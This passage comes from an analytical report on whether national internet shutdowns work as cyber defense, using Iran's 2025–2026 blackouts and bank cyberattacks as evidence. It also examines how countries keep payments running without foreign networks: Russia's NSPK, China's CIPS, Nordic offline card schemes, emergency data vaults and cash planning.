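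The December 2019 test included simulated attacks on a small scale, and at least half of them succeeded. Even a much better exercise would be of limited use to a state with weaker AI than its rival. Its hired attackers would use the AI available to them, and the rival's better AI might find a link to the outside that they had missed. A successful break-in would reveal a hole to fix, but a failed one would show only that the closure stopped attackers as good as the state's own.

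## Iran's shutdowns of 2025 and 2026 as a test under attack

Iran closed its connections to the outside world during two wars in which its enemies were also hacking it, so its experience can show more than Russia's exercises can. In June 2025 the government said it did this to defend against hacking. The evidence is still hard to interpret, because bombs were falling on the same infrastructure and the government controlled much of what Iranians could report.

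| Date | Connection to the outside | Attacks and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 June 2025 | Slowdowns after Israel's first air strikes | – |
| 17 June 2025 | Government confirms deliberate restrictions | Banks Sepah and Pasargad lose data |
| 18 June 2025 | Near-total blackout | Hackers claim an attack on the Nobitex exchange |
| 19 June to early July 2025 | Gradual return | Hackers publish alleged Bank Mellat data |
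| 8 January 2026 | Blackout during protests | – |
| 15–27 January 2026 | Return in stages | – |
| 28 February 2026 | Blackout as US and Israeli strikes begin | Hacked prayer app and news sites |
| 9–15 March 2026 | Blackout continues, with fewer exemptions | Sepah and Melli outage, then failures of domestic apps |
| 26 May 2026 | Partial return | – |
| 13 June 2026 | Partly open | Attack on a network shared by four banks |
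| 23 June 2026 | Partly open | Attack on card services at three banks |

### The bank attacks of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. *From .com to .gov* (Payande and Charkameh, 2025), an essay that draws on Payande's experience of the blackout, describes how the restrictions built up. Traffic fell sharply from 14 June. On 15 June people requested far more data than usual but received much less, which suggests that the authorities were deliberately slowing connections.

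On 17 June attackers destroyed data at Bank Pasargad and at Bank Sepah, which pays Iran's armed forces. Hamidreza Amouzegar of Dotin, an Iranian supplier of banking software, later described the attack on LinkedIn, as reported in Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025). By his account, Sepah's main data centre had gone offline and all its stored data seemed corrupt. When engineers tried the backup site, they found the same damage. Predatory Sparrow, a pro-Israel hacking group, claimed responsibility for the attack on Sepah.

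After service disruptions in 2022, Dotin had built Samsonite, a portable data centre in a suitcase that could process card payments for short periods without the bank's main network. Pasargad already had one and restored limited services by early 19 June. Sepah didn't, and its customers could use their cards again only by 20 June, after engineers rebuilt the system from partial offline backups. Amouzegar says that Sepah fully recovered on 27 June and that Samsonite had by then processed more than 60 million transactions. That is about two days' normal business for a bank that handles a billion transactions a month.

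His company made the device, and he may overstate the recovery. Iran International's *Banking disruptions persist in Iran after cyberattacks target Sepah, Pasargad*, published on 29 June, reports that online banking, mobile banking and cash machines at both banks were still largely unusable. But his account supports the Australian advice to keep offline backups and spare equipment, because the connected backup site failed along with the main one.

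The government confirmed on the day of the bank attack that it was deliberately restricting the internet. Its spokesperson, Fatemeh Mohajerani, called the measures "temporary, targeted, and controlled", according to The Record's *Iran curbs internet access to ward off Israel's cyberattacks*. Two days later the communications ministry blamed the enemy's "abuse of the country's communication network", according to Bloomberg's *Iran Shuts Down Internet in Bid to Tackle Mounting Cyber Attacks* (2025).

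On 18 June Predatory Sparrow also claimed an attack on Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Estimated losses range from about $82 million to more than $90 million. Later that day the monitoring group NetBlocks reported a near-total blackout, with connectivity at about 3% of normal. The attackers therefore hit the banks, and probably the exchange, while the network was slow but still partly open. This counts against partial restrictions as a defense, but it offers little evidence about whether full closure works.

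It is also unclear how the attackers got in. An Iranian news site, Rouydad 24, blamed a "physical malware intrusion" for Sepah's trouble in restoring its data. If this means somebody carried the malware into the building, a closed gateway wouldn't have stopped it, but the phrase is vague and comes from a single report.

Iran International reports that on 24 June a different group published data from more than 32 million accounts, which it said it had taken from Bank Mellat. The group could have held the data for months, so its publication during the restrictions doesn't show that the theft happened then.

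Payande and Charkameh see the shutdown as an improvised defense, which Iran needed partly because sanctions had weakened its other defenses. Companies that can't buy from trusted foreign suppliers use smuggled or second-hand equipment, often with altered software and backdoors. Payande and Charkameh believe attackers exploited these weaknesses, but don't trace any particular intrusion to such equipment. If they are right, some of the vulnerable equipment was already inside Iran's network when the government closed the gateway.

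### The January blackout

The next shutdown had little to do with foreign hackers. Protests began on 28 December 2025, and on 8 January the authorities cut the country off from the global internet. Filterwatch, a group that tracks internet censorship in Iran, reports that they also shut down mobile phones, landlines and the National Information Network, Iran's domestic network of sites and services. But it also says a messaging app connected hundreds of thousands of people over domestic infrastructure that stayed in operation, so the domestic cut was probably incomplete or shorter than the international one.

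Text messaging returned on 15 and 16 January, and domestic platforms followed on the 17th. Google Search came back before most other foreign services, which returned more widely between the 23rd and the 27th. On 12 February, traffic was still at 58.9% of its earlier level. The shutdown gave the authorities practice in closing the network and reopening it selectively weeks before the war, but it was not a test of cyber defense.

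### The wartime shutdown seen from outside

American and Israeli strikes began in the early hours of 28 February 2026. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation*, which draws on data from several monitoring organizations, records a sudden fall in traffic at about 10:30. By about 15:30, traffic at the three main operators was close to zero. The strikes themselves may have caused some of the loss. *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions reports that they had damaged fibre-optic cables.

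Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka measured this shutdown using public routing records and data from Censys, a company that scans the whole internet daily for computers that answer. They also sent test signals from rented servers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York to one address in each of 4,417 Iranian address blocks.

In the scans, the number of visible Iranian computers fell from about 935,000 in January to between 10,000 and 11,000 in late March and early April, about 1% of the January figure. Even that count is too high, because Censys keeps computers on its list for up to three days after they stop responding. On the lowest day, 18 March, it listed 9,873 computers, but only about 3,700 were responding. In the team's own tests in April, about 97% of the address blocks gave no reply, and the result barely changed between cities or over 18 days. But the routing records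 still showed routes from abroad to most of Iran's address blocks.

On 26 May the same 430 or so blocks began answering all five servers within about 18 hours, which points to a single central decision. The share of blocks answering rose from about 2% to 10.5%. The team tested only one address per block, and that address might not belong to any computer, so these percentages don't measure how much of Iran was back online. Cloudflare (2026), which handles internet traffic for many websites, saw Iranian traffic peak that day at 40% of the year's highest level.

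Scans alone would have given a misleading picture of the reopening. Some weeks later Censys counted about 3.3 million Iranian computers, 3.6 times as many as before the shutdowns. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that about 89% of them did not exist. A device at the gateway was answering one type of query for addresses that no computer used, always with the same 46 bytes. These replies also made the count rise sevenfold between early April and 19 May, which could easily be mistaken for a gradual reopening. They would also add false entries to an attacker's map of the country, though a program could learn to ignore identical replies.

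Some sources give the length of the shutdown as 86 days and others as 88, because they use different start dates and count the days differently. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka treat 28 February as partial enforcement and date the full closure to 1 March, when 99.1% of the computers on the Censys list stopped answering. From 1 March to 26 May is 86 days. NetBlocks started from 28 February and called 26 May "day 88", after 2,093 hours, according to Miami Herald's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout*. That is just over 87 full days, or 88 if the first and last days both count.

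### What stayed reachable

For defense, it matters which computers stayed reachable during the closure, as well as how many. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka identified those that Censys saw on at least 12 of 14 days when the count was lowest, and traced the routes to them. Of the roughly 7,150 such computers in the networks they list, about 4,700 were in networks that relied entirely on Iran's gateways. The mobile operator MCCI had about 2,500 of these and the hosting company HostIran about 1,200. Most of the rest belonged to state telecom networks and the gateway operator.

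Many of the others had never been behind the closed gateway. Some networks only appeared to be Iranian. ArvanCloud, a cloud company, was reachable almost entirely through points abroad. SabaIdea, which runs Iranian video sites, had five of its 15 address blocks on a British-based network that Iran couldn't block without disrupting that network's other customers.

The computers behind the gateway that still answered from abroad were valuable targets, because they included equipment that a mobile network and a national backbone need to work. They may have been very hard to break into, but the shutdown hadn't removed the route to them.

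The authorities also exempted some users from the shutdown. According to Filterwatch, newsrooms, some government systems and holders of "white" SIM cards stayed online from the first hours. A "Pro Internet" plan, initially limited to 500 users, offered businesses a connection after identity checks. Other people used smuggled or shared satellite connections. Attackers could run a remote control channel over any of these links, and officials' phones are attractive targets for spies.

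The government later cut back some exemptions. Filterwatch's *Is Iran Bracing for a Repeat of January?* (2026) describes reports that on 13 March the head of Iran's cyberspace council ordered restrictions on white SIM cards at the oil ministry. Two days later the remaining traffic fell sharply again. The cutbacks could have been a response to intruders using those connections, or an effort to tighten control over information.

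### Domestic services during the war

The outside measurements do not show whether people in Iran could still use services on the domestic network. Filterwatch, relying on user reports, says the switch to domestic services on 28 February went much more smoothly than in January. State-aligned media published lists of sites that still worked, including maps, translation, video, messaging and government services. These services had few interruptions for about the first ten days.

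Iran's domestic online services became much less reliable from 13 March. The messaging app Bale stopped working for many users on the evening of 14 March, and Rubika, a larger one, was offline by the next day. Eitaa, a third messaging app, said it would delete files larger than 50 megabytes because of storage limits. The ride-hailing service Snapp and two state-run news agencies also had outages. A resident who reported a suspicious vehicle told Filterwatch that the police couldn't check its number plate because their system was down.

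Heavy use, bomb damage, cyberattacks and the government's own measures could each explain some of this. The gateway operator told system administrators to back up their data urgently. Some Iranian specialists took this as preparation for cyberattacks, while others expected an even wider shutdown. Whatever the cause, services that coped with the first ten days had serious trouble in the third week. A one-day isolation test like Russia's would have missed this.

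Iran's cyberspace chief, Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, gave a more favourable account in November 2026. He admitted that the domestic network was below its target but said banking, ride-hailing and messaging stayed fully operational when the outside connection was down, according to Report.az's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026). His claim conflicts with the March outages, unless he meant only that these services can run without foreign connections when nothing else goes wrong.

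### The Sepah and Melli outage of March 2026

Online services at Bank Sepah and Bank Melli failed on 9 or 10 March, well into the blackout, and stayed down for more than a week. If foreign hackers caused the outage from outside, it would be strong evidence against the shutdown as a defense, but the cause remains uncertain.

A missile destroyed a Sepah building in Tehran early on 11 March. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) says the building housed the bank's digital security centre and that only card services were working at Sepah and Melli. The outage began before the strike, so the strike can't have started it. IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) says damage at one site wouldn't normally disrupt a whole banking network. The strike could well have delayed Sepah's recovery, but it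 doesn't explain Melli's problems.

Domestic media denied that anyone had hacked the banks and blamed a "system switch" or hardware changes. Routine upgrades are unlikely during a week of bombardment, though an emergency move to other equipment is possible. The Jerusalem Post reported that the central bank claimed both banks were working as usual. That claim is hard to reconcile with the other official explanation.

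The Jerusalem Post called the outage an "apparent cyber attack". The Iranian outlet Tabnak, citing Saberin News, said Melli had shut down its own servers to avoid an attack like one that had reportedly hit Sepah, according to Filterwatch. This would explain why both banks failed at about the same time and why officials could deny that hackers had broken into Melli. But the account is second-hand, and nobody seems to have published technical evidence for it.

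The most reasonable reading is a suspected attack on Sepah and perhaps a precautionary disconnection at Melli. Even a confirmed attack wouldn't show that hackers had come through the closed gateway. Attackers had been inside Sepah nine months earlier and might have left something behind, or an insider could have helped. If Melli disconnected itself to stay safe, its customers lost online banking because of the defense.

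### The attacks after the reopening

The best-confirmed attacks on banks in 2026 came after 26 May. From 13 June, a cyberattack disrupted Melli, Tejarat, Saderat and the Export Development Bank. Dawn's *Iran says limited cyberattack disrupts services at four banks, state media says* (2026) reports that the attack hit communications infrastructure the four banks shared. Officials said the attackers hadn't reached customer data or deleted anything. By the next day, card services were working again at Tejarat and Saderat, according to Xinhua's *"Limited" cyberattack disrupts 4 Iranian banks' services, no data leakage reported* (2026).

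On 23 June attackers disrupted card services at Melli, Saderat and Tejarat. *Iran's Banking Sector Under Sustained Cyber Pressure*, by the Iranian-American organization NIAC, says that the state company that runs the card network then itself suspended parts of it to keep the intruders out. Customers of at least six other banks reported problems in the following days. In early July the central bank again reassured the public after an attack on systems that were returning to service, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran central bank says no new disruption after banking cyberattack* (2026).

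Iran acknowledged at least two attacks on its banks within a month of reopening, while the 88 days before that had only the disputed outage in March. This is consistent with the shutdown having worked, but it has other possible explanations. During the bombing, an enemy that wanted to stop Sepah from paying soldiers could use a missile, and someone did. Hacking becomes relatively more useful when governments want to do damage without dropping bombs. The intruders may also have entered the banks before or during the blackout and waited.

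Iran also wasn't as exposed as it had been before. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) describes the reconnection as gradual and uneven. *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026), by the conflict-data group ACLED, found on 5 June that many restrictions remained. Like the 2025 attacks, the June attacks therefore show that partly restricting a network doesn't keep capable attackers out.

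### Do shutdowns work as cyber defense?

Emilio Iasiello, an intelligence analyst, argues in OODA Loop's *Pulling the Plug* that internet shutdowns mostly fail as a defense because capable states gain access long before a war. In his account, Iran's enemies had already used mobile networks and traffic cameras to learn the movements of important targets, which helped them kill the Supreme Leader in the opening strikes. Intruders inside a network can spread and activate malicious software without using the public internet. Iasiello adds that a shutdown cuts defenders off from foreign warnings and help with recovery, and that satellite links get around it.

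He accepts that the blackout may have stalled attacks for a while and that shutdowns can stop less skilled hackers. CSIS analysts give the idea somewhat more credit, writing that the blackout could make further intrusions and propaganda from abroad less effective.

Iasiello's best evidence is from before the blackout. It shows that Iran closed its gateways too late to prevent the opening attack, but not what effect the closure had over the next twelve weeks. The hacks that CSIS describes also came at the start of the war. Hackers used a prayer app with more than five million downloads to offer amnesty to anyone who defected, and posted anti-government messages on the front page of a state news agency.

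Some of the methods Iasiello describes also need a live connection. A hijacked traffic camera is of little use to an analyst abroad if its pictures can't leave the country. Attackers might arrange another way out, such as a satellite terminal near the camera, but somebody would have to install it and could get caught. Iasiello says this kind of intelligence becomes less useful once fighting disrupts people's routines, so a wartime shutdown may stop it when it matters less.

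Iasiello's argument is much stronger for destructive software that is already in place and runs on a timer, although offline backups like Sepah's would still help. He recommends resilience, including dividing networks into sections and responding quickly, instead of disconnection. But a government can do both, and Sepah partially recovered from offline copies while the country was largely disconnected.

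The dispute also depends on what the government was trying to achieve. ACLED points out that the restrictions of 2026 began with the protests, months before the war. In November Aghamiri said that Iran would keep restricting access to stop the United States and Israel from influencing public opinion. A government with that aim will leave its own media and supporters connected, whereas one mainly worried about intruders would examine those connections first. A shutdown designed for defense may therefore be able to protect a country better than Iran's did.

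### Why silence isn't evidence of protection

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Iran normally suffers 20 serious cyberattacks a month and half become public, producing ten reports. During a blackout, only two reports appear. If half of all attacks still become public, there were four attacks, an 80% fall that coincided with the shutdown. If one in five becomes public, there were ten attacks. If one in ten does, there were 20, and the shutdown prevented none. The two reports fit all three cases equally well.

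The share of attacks that becomes public almost certainly falls during a shutdown. Customers can't post that their bank's app has failed, journalists abroad can't reach them, and foreign security companies lose data from their products inside the country. Officials can describe an attack as maintenance with less risk of contradiction. CSIS also warns that a blackout makes it harder to tell whether hackers or the government's own controls caused a service to fail. The headline of a report on Iran's hacking abroad, *'There are a lot more attacks happening that aren't being reported'* (Klepper, 2026), suggests that many attacks stay hidden even in open countries.

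A blackout hides some attacks better than others. Spies, and saboteurs who are waiting for orders, have no reason to announce anything, so their silence is little evidence that they are absent. A group like Predatory Sparrow wants publicity and can post its claims from outside Iran, so its silence is slightly better evidence that it hasn't attacked.

Knowing when the June 2026 attackers first entered the banks' network would be far more useful than a count of reports. If they got in before 28 February, the shutdown left them in place. If they got in during the shutdown, they found a way past the closed gateways or had help inside. If they got in after 26 May, the shutdown may have kept them out until then. Meysam Zohourian, a member of parliament, said after the second attack that nobody had yet established where the attacks came from or how they worked, and that replacing hardware hadn't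 fully solved the problem.

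## Keeping payments going without foreign networks

During its blackouts, Iran could keep card payments going wherever banks still worked, because a state company runs the card network inside the country. Many other countries have no such network. If they closed their gateways, most card payments could fail at once, even if nobody had attacked a bank, because approvals may travel through computers abroad. A government that wants the option to disconnect has to find out which payments are routed abroad and prepare substitutes for them.

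### How a payment travels

A card payment usually involves four parties, which Sweden's central bank lists in the Riksbank's *Offline payments*. They are the customer, the shop, the acquirer (the company that handles card payments for the shop) and the issuer (the bank that gave the customer the card). A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the acquirer to the issuer. A normal purchase goes like this:

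1. The shop's terminal reads the card and sends a request to the acquirer.
2. The acquirer passes the request to the card network's switch, a computer that works out from the card number which bank issued the card and forwards the request there.
3. The issuer checks that nobody has blocked the card and that the account holds enough money, then sends its approval back the same way.
4. Later, the network adds up what each bank owes the others, and the banks settle the difference, often through accounts at the central bank.

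A transfer between two banks in the same country is simpler. The payer's bank deducts the money and sends a message to a domestic clearing system, the central bank moves the sum from one bank's account to the other's, and the second bank credits the recipient. For a transfer abroad, banks usually send each other messages over SWIFT, a Belgian-based network that carries only messages, and the money moves through accounts that banks hold with one another.

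| Step | Network it needs |
|---|---|
| Terminal to acquirer | Domestic, or foreign if the acquirer's computers are abroad |
| Acquirer to issuer | Usually foreign with Visa or Mastercard, domestic with a national switch |
| Issuer's check of the account | Domestic, or foreign if the bank keeps its systems abroad |
| Approval by the card's own chip | None at the time of purchase |
| Transfer between two domestic banks | Usually domestic |
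| Transfer to a bank abroad | Foreign |
| Cash purchase | None |

Välimäki (2023), a board member of the Bank of Finland, said in the speech *Finland's experiences with sector-wide backup solutions* that several banks in Finland ran their core systems outside the country, mostly beyond the Baltic, and that much of the processing of Finnish card payments also took place abroad. The data travelled through undersea cables, so a broken cable could cut customers off from their accounts even if their bank had a branch nearby.

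### Russia's domestic switch

Russia moved the second step of a card payment onto its own territory years before it needed to. In 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over the annexation of Crimea, Visa and Mastercard suspended service to two Russian banks. Few ordinary customers noticed, but the two companies processed about 90% of payment transactions in Russia, according to The Moscow Times. The government responded with a law requiring them to route domestic payments through a new National Payment Card System (NSPK), which has processed domestic Visa and Mastercard payments since 2015 (Interfax, 2022).

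Shoppers had no reason to notice the change because they kept their cards and accounts. The acquirer sent each payment request to a switch in Russia, which forwarded it to the issuer. This domestic route was already in daily use when Visa and Mastercard left on 10 March 2022. The Bank of Russia's *All payment cards issued by Russian banks continue to operate as normal* (2022) told customers that their cards would work at home until the expiry date but no longer abroad or in foreign online shops. Apple Pay and Google Pay also stopped working. The central bank had an interest in reassuring people, but Mastercard gave Fortune (2022) the same explanation, that a switch run by the central bank now processed the cards.

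The cards still worked in May 2026, more than four years later. By then their security certificates from the foreign networks had lapsed, according to www1.ru's *Cards are gone, plastic remains* (2026), and a central bank official said the cards should gradually leave the market. On chip cards, such certificates can let a terminal check that a card is genuine without contacting the bank. Their lapse therefore probably matters most when terminals cannot reach the bank, which is when a disconnected country might need the certificates.

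A switch keeps existing foreign-brand cards working, but a country also needs its own brand for new ones. NSPK launched Mir, a Russian card network, but at first most people stayed with Visa and Mastercard. A 2017 law required banks to pay pensions and public-sector salaries through Mir cards, and the number of Mir cards rose from 2 million in 2016 to 95 million in 2020, according to PYMNTS's *Russia’s Payments System Gets Around Mastercard, Visa Departure*. Only a few countries accept Mir, most of them former Soviet states.

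Russians can also pay from one bank account to another without a card, through the central bank's Faster Payments System. It carried 18.3 billion transactions worth 103 trillion roubles in 2025, according to the Bank of Russia's *Number of companies accepting SBP payments reaches three million* (2026). The central bank also built SPFS, a substitute for SWIFT that lets Russian banks send each other payment instructions without going through a foreign company. SPFS is less useful for foreign trade, because the foreign bank has to join as well and may fear sanctions if it does.

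Russia's experience is good evidence that a country can lose its foreign card companies and keep its shops open. But Russia's domestic payment switch had already been in routine use for seven years. A government that started only after the companies had left would have to connect every bank and acquirer while customers couldn't pay. The departure also differed from an attack because Visa and Mastercard announced it days in advance and nobody was trying to break the switch at the same time.

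### China's CIPS and its use of SWIFT

China's best-known alternative is the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), launched in 2015, which clears and settles yuan payments between Chinese and foreign banks. It processed 182.8 trillion yuan (about $27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited in 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). That exceeds the 180.2 trillion yuan China Daily gives for all of 2025. Growth was 43% in 2024 but only 3% in 2025, according to Báo Mới's *Giao dịch nhân dân tệ qua hệ thống thanh toán*.

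CIPS handles large payments between institutions. In March 2026, a record month at the time, it processed an average of 920.5 billion yuan a day in about 36,000 transactions, according to FXC Intelligence, a company that analyses cross-border payments. That is roughly 26 million yuan per transaction. By May, the daily average had fallen to 674 billion yuan.

Xinhua reported that 211 institutions took part in CIPS directly at the end of August, and another 1,642 took part through them. SWIFT has more than 11,000 institutions, but it serves payments in every currency, while CIPS handles only yuan payments. CIPS has its own messaging system, but according to FXC Intelligence it still relies on SWIFT messages for a large proportion of its transactions. If SWIFT cut off the banks that send those messages, they would have to switch to CIPS messaging before the payments could continue.

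It is hard to tell how far this reliance has shrunk. The Peterson Institute, an American think tank, observed in September 2026 that the yuan's share of payments on SWIFT had fallen from a peak of 4.7% in July 2024 while CIPS volumes kept setting records, and concluded that more yuan payments were bypassing SWIFT. *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026) reports that China's central bank governor puts the yuan's share of global payments at 6% to 7% if CIPS and transfers within banks are included, compared with 3% to 4% in SWIFT data. The gap supports the Peterson Institute's reading, but part of it comes from transfers within banks, so it doesn't measure how many CIPS payments could work without SWIFT.

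For a country preparing for a crisis, the number of banks already connected to CIPS may matter more than its record volumes. Standard Chartered's chief economist for Greater China told Bloomberg, according to Báo Mới, that CIPS is important because it works and payments can easily move to it when necessary. This is a sensible view of a reserve system, and Russia's switch succeeded because its replacement system was also working before it was needed.

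Still, CIPS mainly protects China from exclusion by others. It would help much less if China closed its own gateways, because a payment to a bank in Dubai has to leave the country whichever system carries it. The government would have to exempt CIPS from the closure, and an attacker could try to get in through each exempted connection.

### Offline card payments

A shop can also take card payments offline. The customer inserts the card and enters the PIN, and the chip approves or declines the purchase. The chip keeps a running total of the customer's offline spending and declines purchases once the total reaches the issuer's limit. A successful online payment resets the total. The terminal stores each offline purchase and sends it on when the connection returns.

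Sweden has built its emergency plan on this method. The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets out what banks, card networks and shops agreed. Shops can accept offline purchases at the issuer's risk up to a limit of at least 2,000 kronor (about 200 euros) each, and the card's total offline limit should cover at least a week of a household's essential shopping. If a card has a total limit of 4,000 kronor and its owner spends 1,500 at a supermarket on Monday and again on Wednesday, the chip would approve both purchases. It would refuse another 1,500-kronor purchase on Friday, because the total would reach 4,500.

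The Riksbank wanted the scheme in place by 1 July 2026 and reports in *Offline card payments* (2026) that Sweden met the deadline. Seven card issuers, both big card networks, four acquirers and the main food, pharmacy and fuel groups had joined. The scheme covers food, medicines and fuel at staffed stations, and works only with a physical card and PIN. It includes "the vast majority" of adults' cards from the participating issuers, but not all. Banks still had to update or replace some older cards to raise their limits, on timetables that each bank agreed with the Riksbank. Meeting the deadline also doesn't prove that terminals in thousands of shops will store a week of purchases.

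Denmark chose a more generous method, deferred authorisation, in which the shop's terminal accepts the purchase without approval and requests it from the issuer later. Nets (2025), a company that processes Danish card payments, still told shops that phone wallets and debit cards with balance checks couldn't work offline. By April 2026, every adult with a Danish-issued Dankort (the domestic card), Visa or Mastercard could pay offline by card or phone for at least a week in most nationwide supermarket chains, according to the Danish Payments Council's *Status of the card payment contingency measure in Denmark*. Pharmacies were to follow by the end of September. That summer, however, Global Finance's *Denmark Readies Emergency Reserve Bank to Fight Cyberattacks* described the scheme as a nationwide pilot that should be fully working by the end of the year.

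The two methods divide the losses differently when a customer has no money. Finland uses both, and *On card-based payments during prolonged disruptions* (2025), a report by the financial industry association Finance Finland, explains who bears the loss in each case.

| Country | What customers can use | Who bears the loss | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Physical card with PIN | The issuer, up to at least 2,000 kronor per purchase | Up to seven days |
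| Denmark | Physical cards and phone wallets | The shop, under deferred authorisation | At least a week |
| Finland | Cards or phones, depending on the shop | The issuer if the chip approves a PIN purchase, otherwise the shop | Roughly a week |

Sweden's rule gives shops a good reason to keep selling, but it excludes people who have only a phone with them. That is a serious drawback because up to 78% of payments at Finnish terminals are contactless, and Swedish habits are probably similar. Denmark's rule serves more customers, but the shop risks not being paid.

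Accepting offline payments is usually worth the risk for a shop. If it sells goods for 100 that cost it 75, and a share *q* of offline purchases never gets paid, it earns on average 100 × (1 − *q*) − 75 per sale, so it makes money as long as *q* is below 25%. Finance Finland says that banks approve most delayed payments without trouble, so a supermarket should normally accept them, especially if its food would otherwise spoil. But the share of unpaid purchases could rise quickly if wages stopped arriving or if criminals learned that terminals could no longer check which cards the banks had blocked. Shops can limit what they sell or how much each customer may spend, and Finance Finland suggests that in a long disruption someone will have to consider financial support for shops and banks.

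All three schemes last about a week, until chips reach their limits and terminals fill up. The issuer can't raise a chip's limit without a connection. The stored purchases must also reach the issuer eventually, and in Sweden and Finland, which have given up their domestic cards, the normal route is the Visa or Mastercard network. Offline payment therefore gives a country time to restore its connections or switch to a domestic route. It wouldn't get Sweden through the three months of isolation that Australia's cyber security agency asks vital services to plan for. Denmark and Norway have more options because they still have national payment infrastructure.

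### Reserve accounts and protected copies

A domestic switch doesn't help if the bank at the other end has lost its records. Finland prepared for this with a law that came into force in July 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February. Välimäki recalled that officials had argued for a national backup before the invasion but failed to persuade people, who said it made more sense to protect the undersea cables and that each bank should look after itself.

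Finland's emergency system has three parts: accounts, payment cards and a scheme for transfers between banks. The Financial Stability Authority, which deals with failing banks, maintains the accounts and cards. If a bank's systems go down, these replace its basic services until it can serve its customers again. The authority was a convenient choice because banks already sent it customers' account details for deposit insurance. The Bank of Finland runs the transfer scheme.

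Only the government can activate the accounts and cards, but the Bank of Finland can start the interbank scheme on its own. It could do so if Finland lost its data connections to the rest of the world while the banks' own systems were unharmed. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Securing daily payments* warns that the authorities may have to restrict what all banks offer, so customers shouldn't expect normal service.

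Denmark is planning something similar but wants the banks to operate more of it. In the speech *Danish economy, financial risks and cash*, Thomsen (2025), governor of the central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, proposed a "data vault" that would continuously collect customers' balances and card details and keep them apart from the banks' own systems. Each bank would also have an emergency platform that could run on this data. Because all banks would use a common format, one bank's platform could serve another's customers. The plan needs legislation. Global Finance describes it as a "Dormant Emergency Bank" for use in a massive, prolonged AI-driven attack. The official summary in FSOR (2026), the annual report of the Danish financial sector's resilience forum, mentions neither a separate bank nor AI.

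American firms have created a voluntary scheme, Sheltered Harbor. According to Martin's *Thwarting Data Nightmares* (2022), participants encrypt a copy of their critical account data at the end of each working day and store it in a vault separate from their own systems. Each also chooses a restoration platform in advance, which may be another bank, to give customers access to their money if all other recovery attempts fail. PYMNTS's *Sheltered Harbor Extends Data Security Solution to More Financial Businesses* reported that about 160 participants held 72% of US deposit accounts, but those figures are several years old. Nobody had needed the vault by then, so it was untested in a real attack.

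A daily copy misses payments made since it was saved. Suppose a bank saves its balances on Monday evening and attackers wipe its systems on Tuesday afternoon. A customer who had 500 on Monday, received wages of 1,500 on Tuesday morning and then paid 900 in rent has 1,100, but the copy in the vault still shows 500. The bank can correct this later from the employer's and the landlord's records. Until then, it might let each customer withdraw a modest fixed amount to limit the harm from any error.

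A vault can also preserve corrupted data. An intruder who altered balances for a month, perhaps without triggering any alarm, would leave false figures in every recent copy. Banks therefore need to keep older copies and compare them with recent ones. The vault must be out of reach of anyone who controls the bank's network. At Iran's Bank Sepah, attackers destroyed the connected backup site along with the main one.

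### Planning for cash

Notes and coins need no network at the moment of payment, but somebody has to get them to people and back again. A simple calculation shows how much a country would need. Suppose ten million adults each spend 20 a day on essentials. They need 200 million a day. If a note takes four days on average to pass from a bank to a customer, then to a shop and back to a bank, about 800 million must be in circulation:

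10 million × 20 × 4 = 800 million

The result depends heavily on those four days. If drivers are short of fuel and shops can deposit their takings only every ten days, the country needs 2 billion in cash. If every adult also hides 100 at home, it needs another billion. A central bank should plan for both, because frightened people hoard cash and the bank can't get more notes quickly if it orders them from abroad.

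Cash at home covers the first few days, before vans and counters are ready. The Riksbank advises Swedes to keep about 90 euros' worth, according to dpa-AFX's *Rolle rückwärts?* (2026). At 20 euros a day, that would last four and a half days. If ten million adults followed such advice, they would hold 900 million euros, slightly more than the 800 million in the example, so the cycle could start without an emergency delivery.

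After that, people need a way to withdraw more cash. Cash machines check balances over the same kinds of connections as card terminals, so they may fail when card payments do. Bank staff could instead pay out a fixed sum, perhaps 140 a week, against an identity document and record it on paper. Some people would claim twice at different branches. Assigning each customer to one branch would prevent most of that but cause long queues.

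Few rich countries still have the habits and staff to fall back on cash. In a Riksbank survey in September 2025, only 5% of Swedes had paid cash for their last purchase. Swedish food shops and pharmacies have had to accept cash since 1 July 2026, but dpa-AFX lists several exceptions, including shops without staffed tills and shops that can show the cost is too high. Lawmakers have set no penalty, and some shops have announced that they will ignore the rule. The law keeps many supermarkets handling cash, which helps, but it won't by itself provide enough tills, change and vans for a whole country.

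Non-cash payments made up 88.4% of Russia's retail turnover in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bank of Russia's *Payment trends in Russia* (2026), which leaves 11.6% in cash. If all electronic payments failed and people bought as much as before, cash sales would have to grow more than eightfold. The increase would be much smaller if the plan covered only food, medicine and fuel.

### The shared switch and foreign trade

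A domestic switch that carries every card payment is an attractive target. Visa and Mastercard payments in Russia used to travel over two separate networks, but both now go through NSPK's switch, as Mir payments do. The Riksbank advises Swedes to hold cards from two networks so that one still works if the other fails, as Dagens PS's *Betalkortet försvinner* explains. In Russia, a card from a second network would not help if NSPK's switch failed.

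Shared payment switches can fail even without an attack. According to Payment Expert (2025), a defect in a data-centre network switch stopped Visa's backup from taking over during its 2018 outage, and a failure at Nets disrupted Danish card payments in 2025. An attack could cause a longer disruption. Iran's card operator had to suspend parts of its own network during the June 2026 intrusion. As with Russia's filtering boxes, one flaw could be enough for a rival with superior AI. The defender can assign its best people to the payment switch and should isolate it as strictly as a power plant's controls, but the switch still has to accept messages from every bank in the country. If an attacker controls one of those banks, disconnecting from foreign networks doesn't remove that route to the switch.

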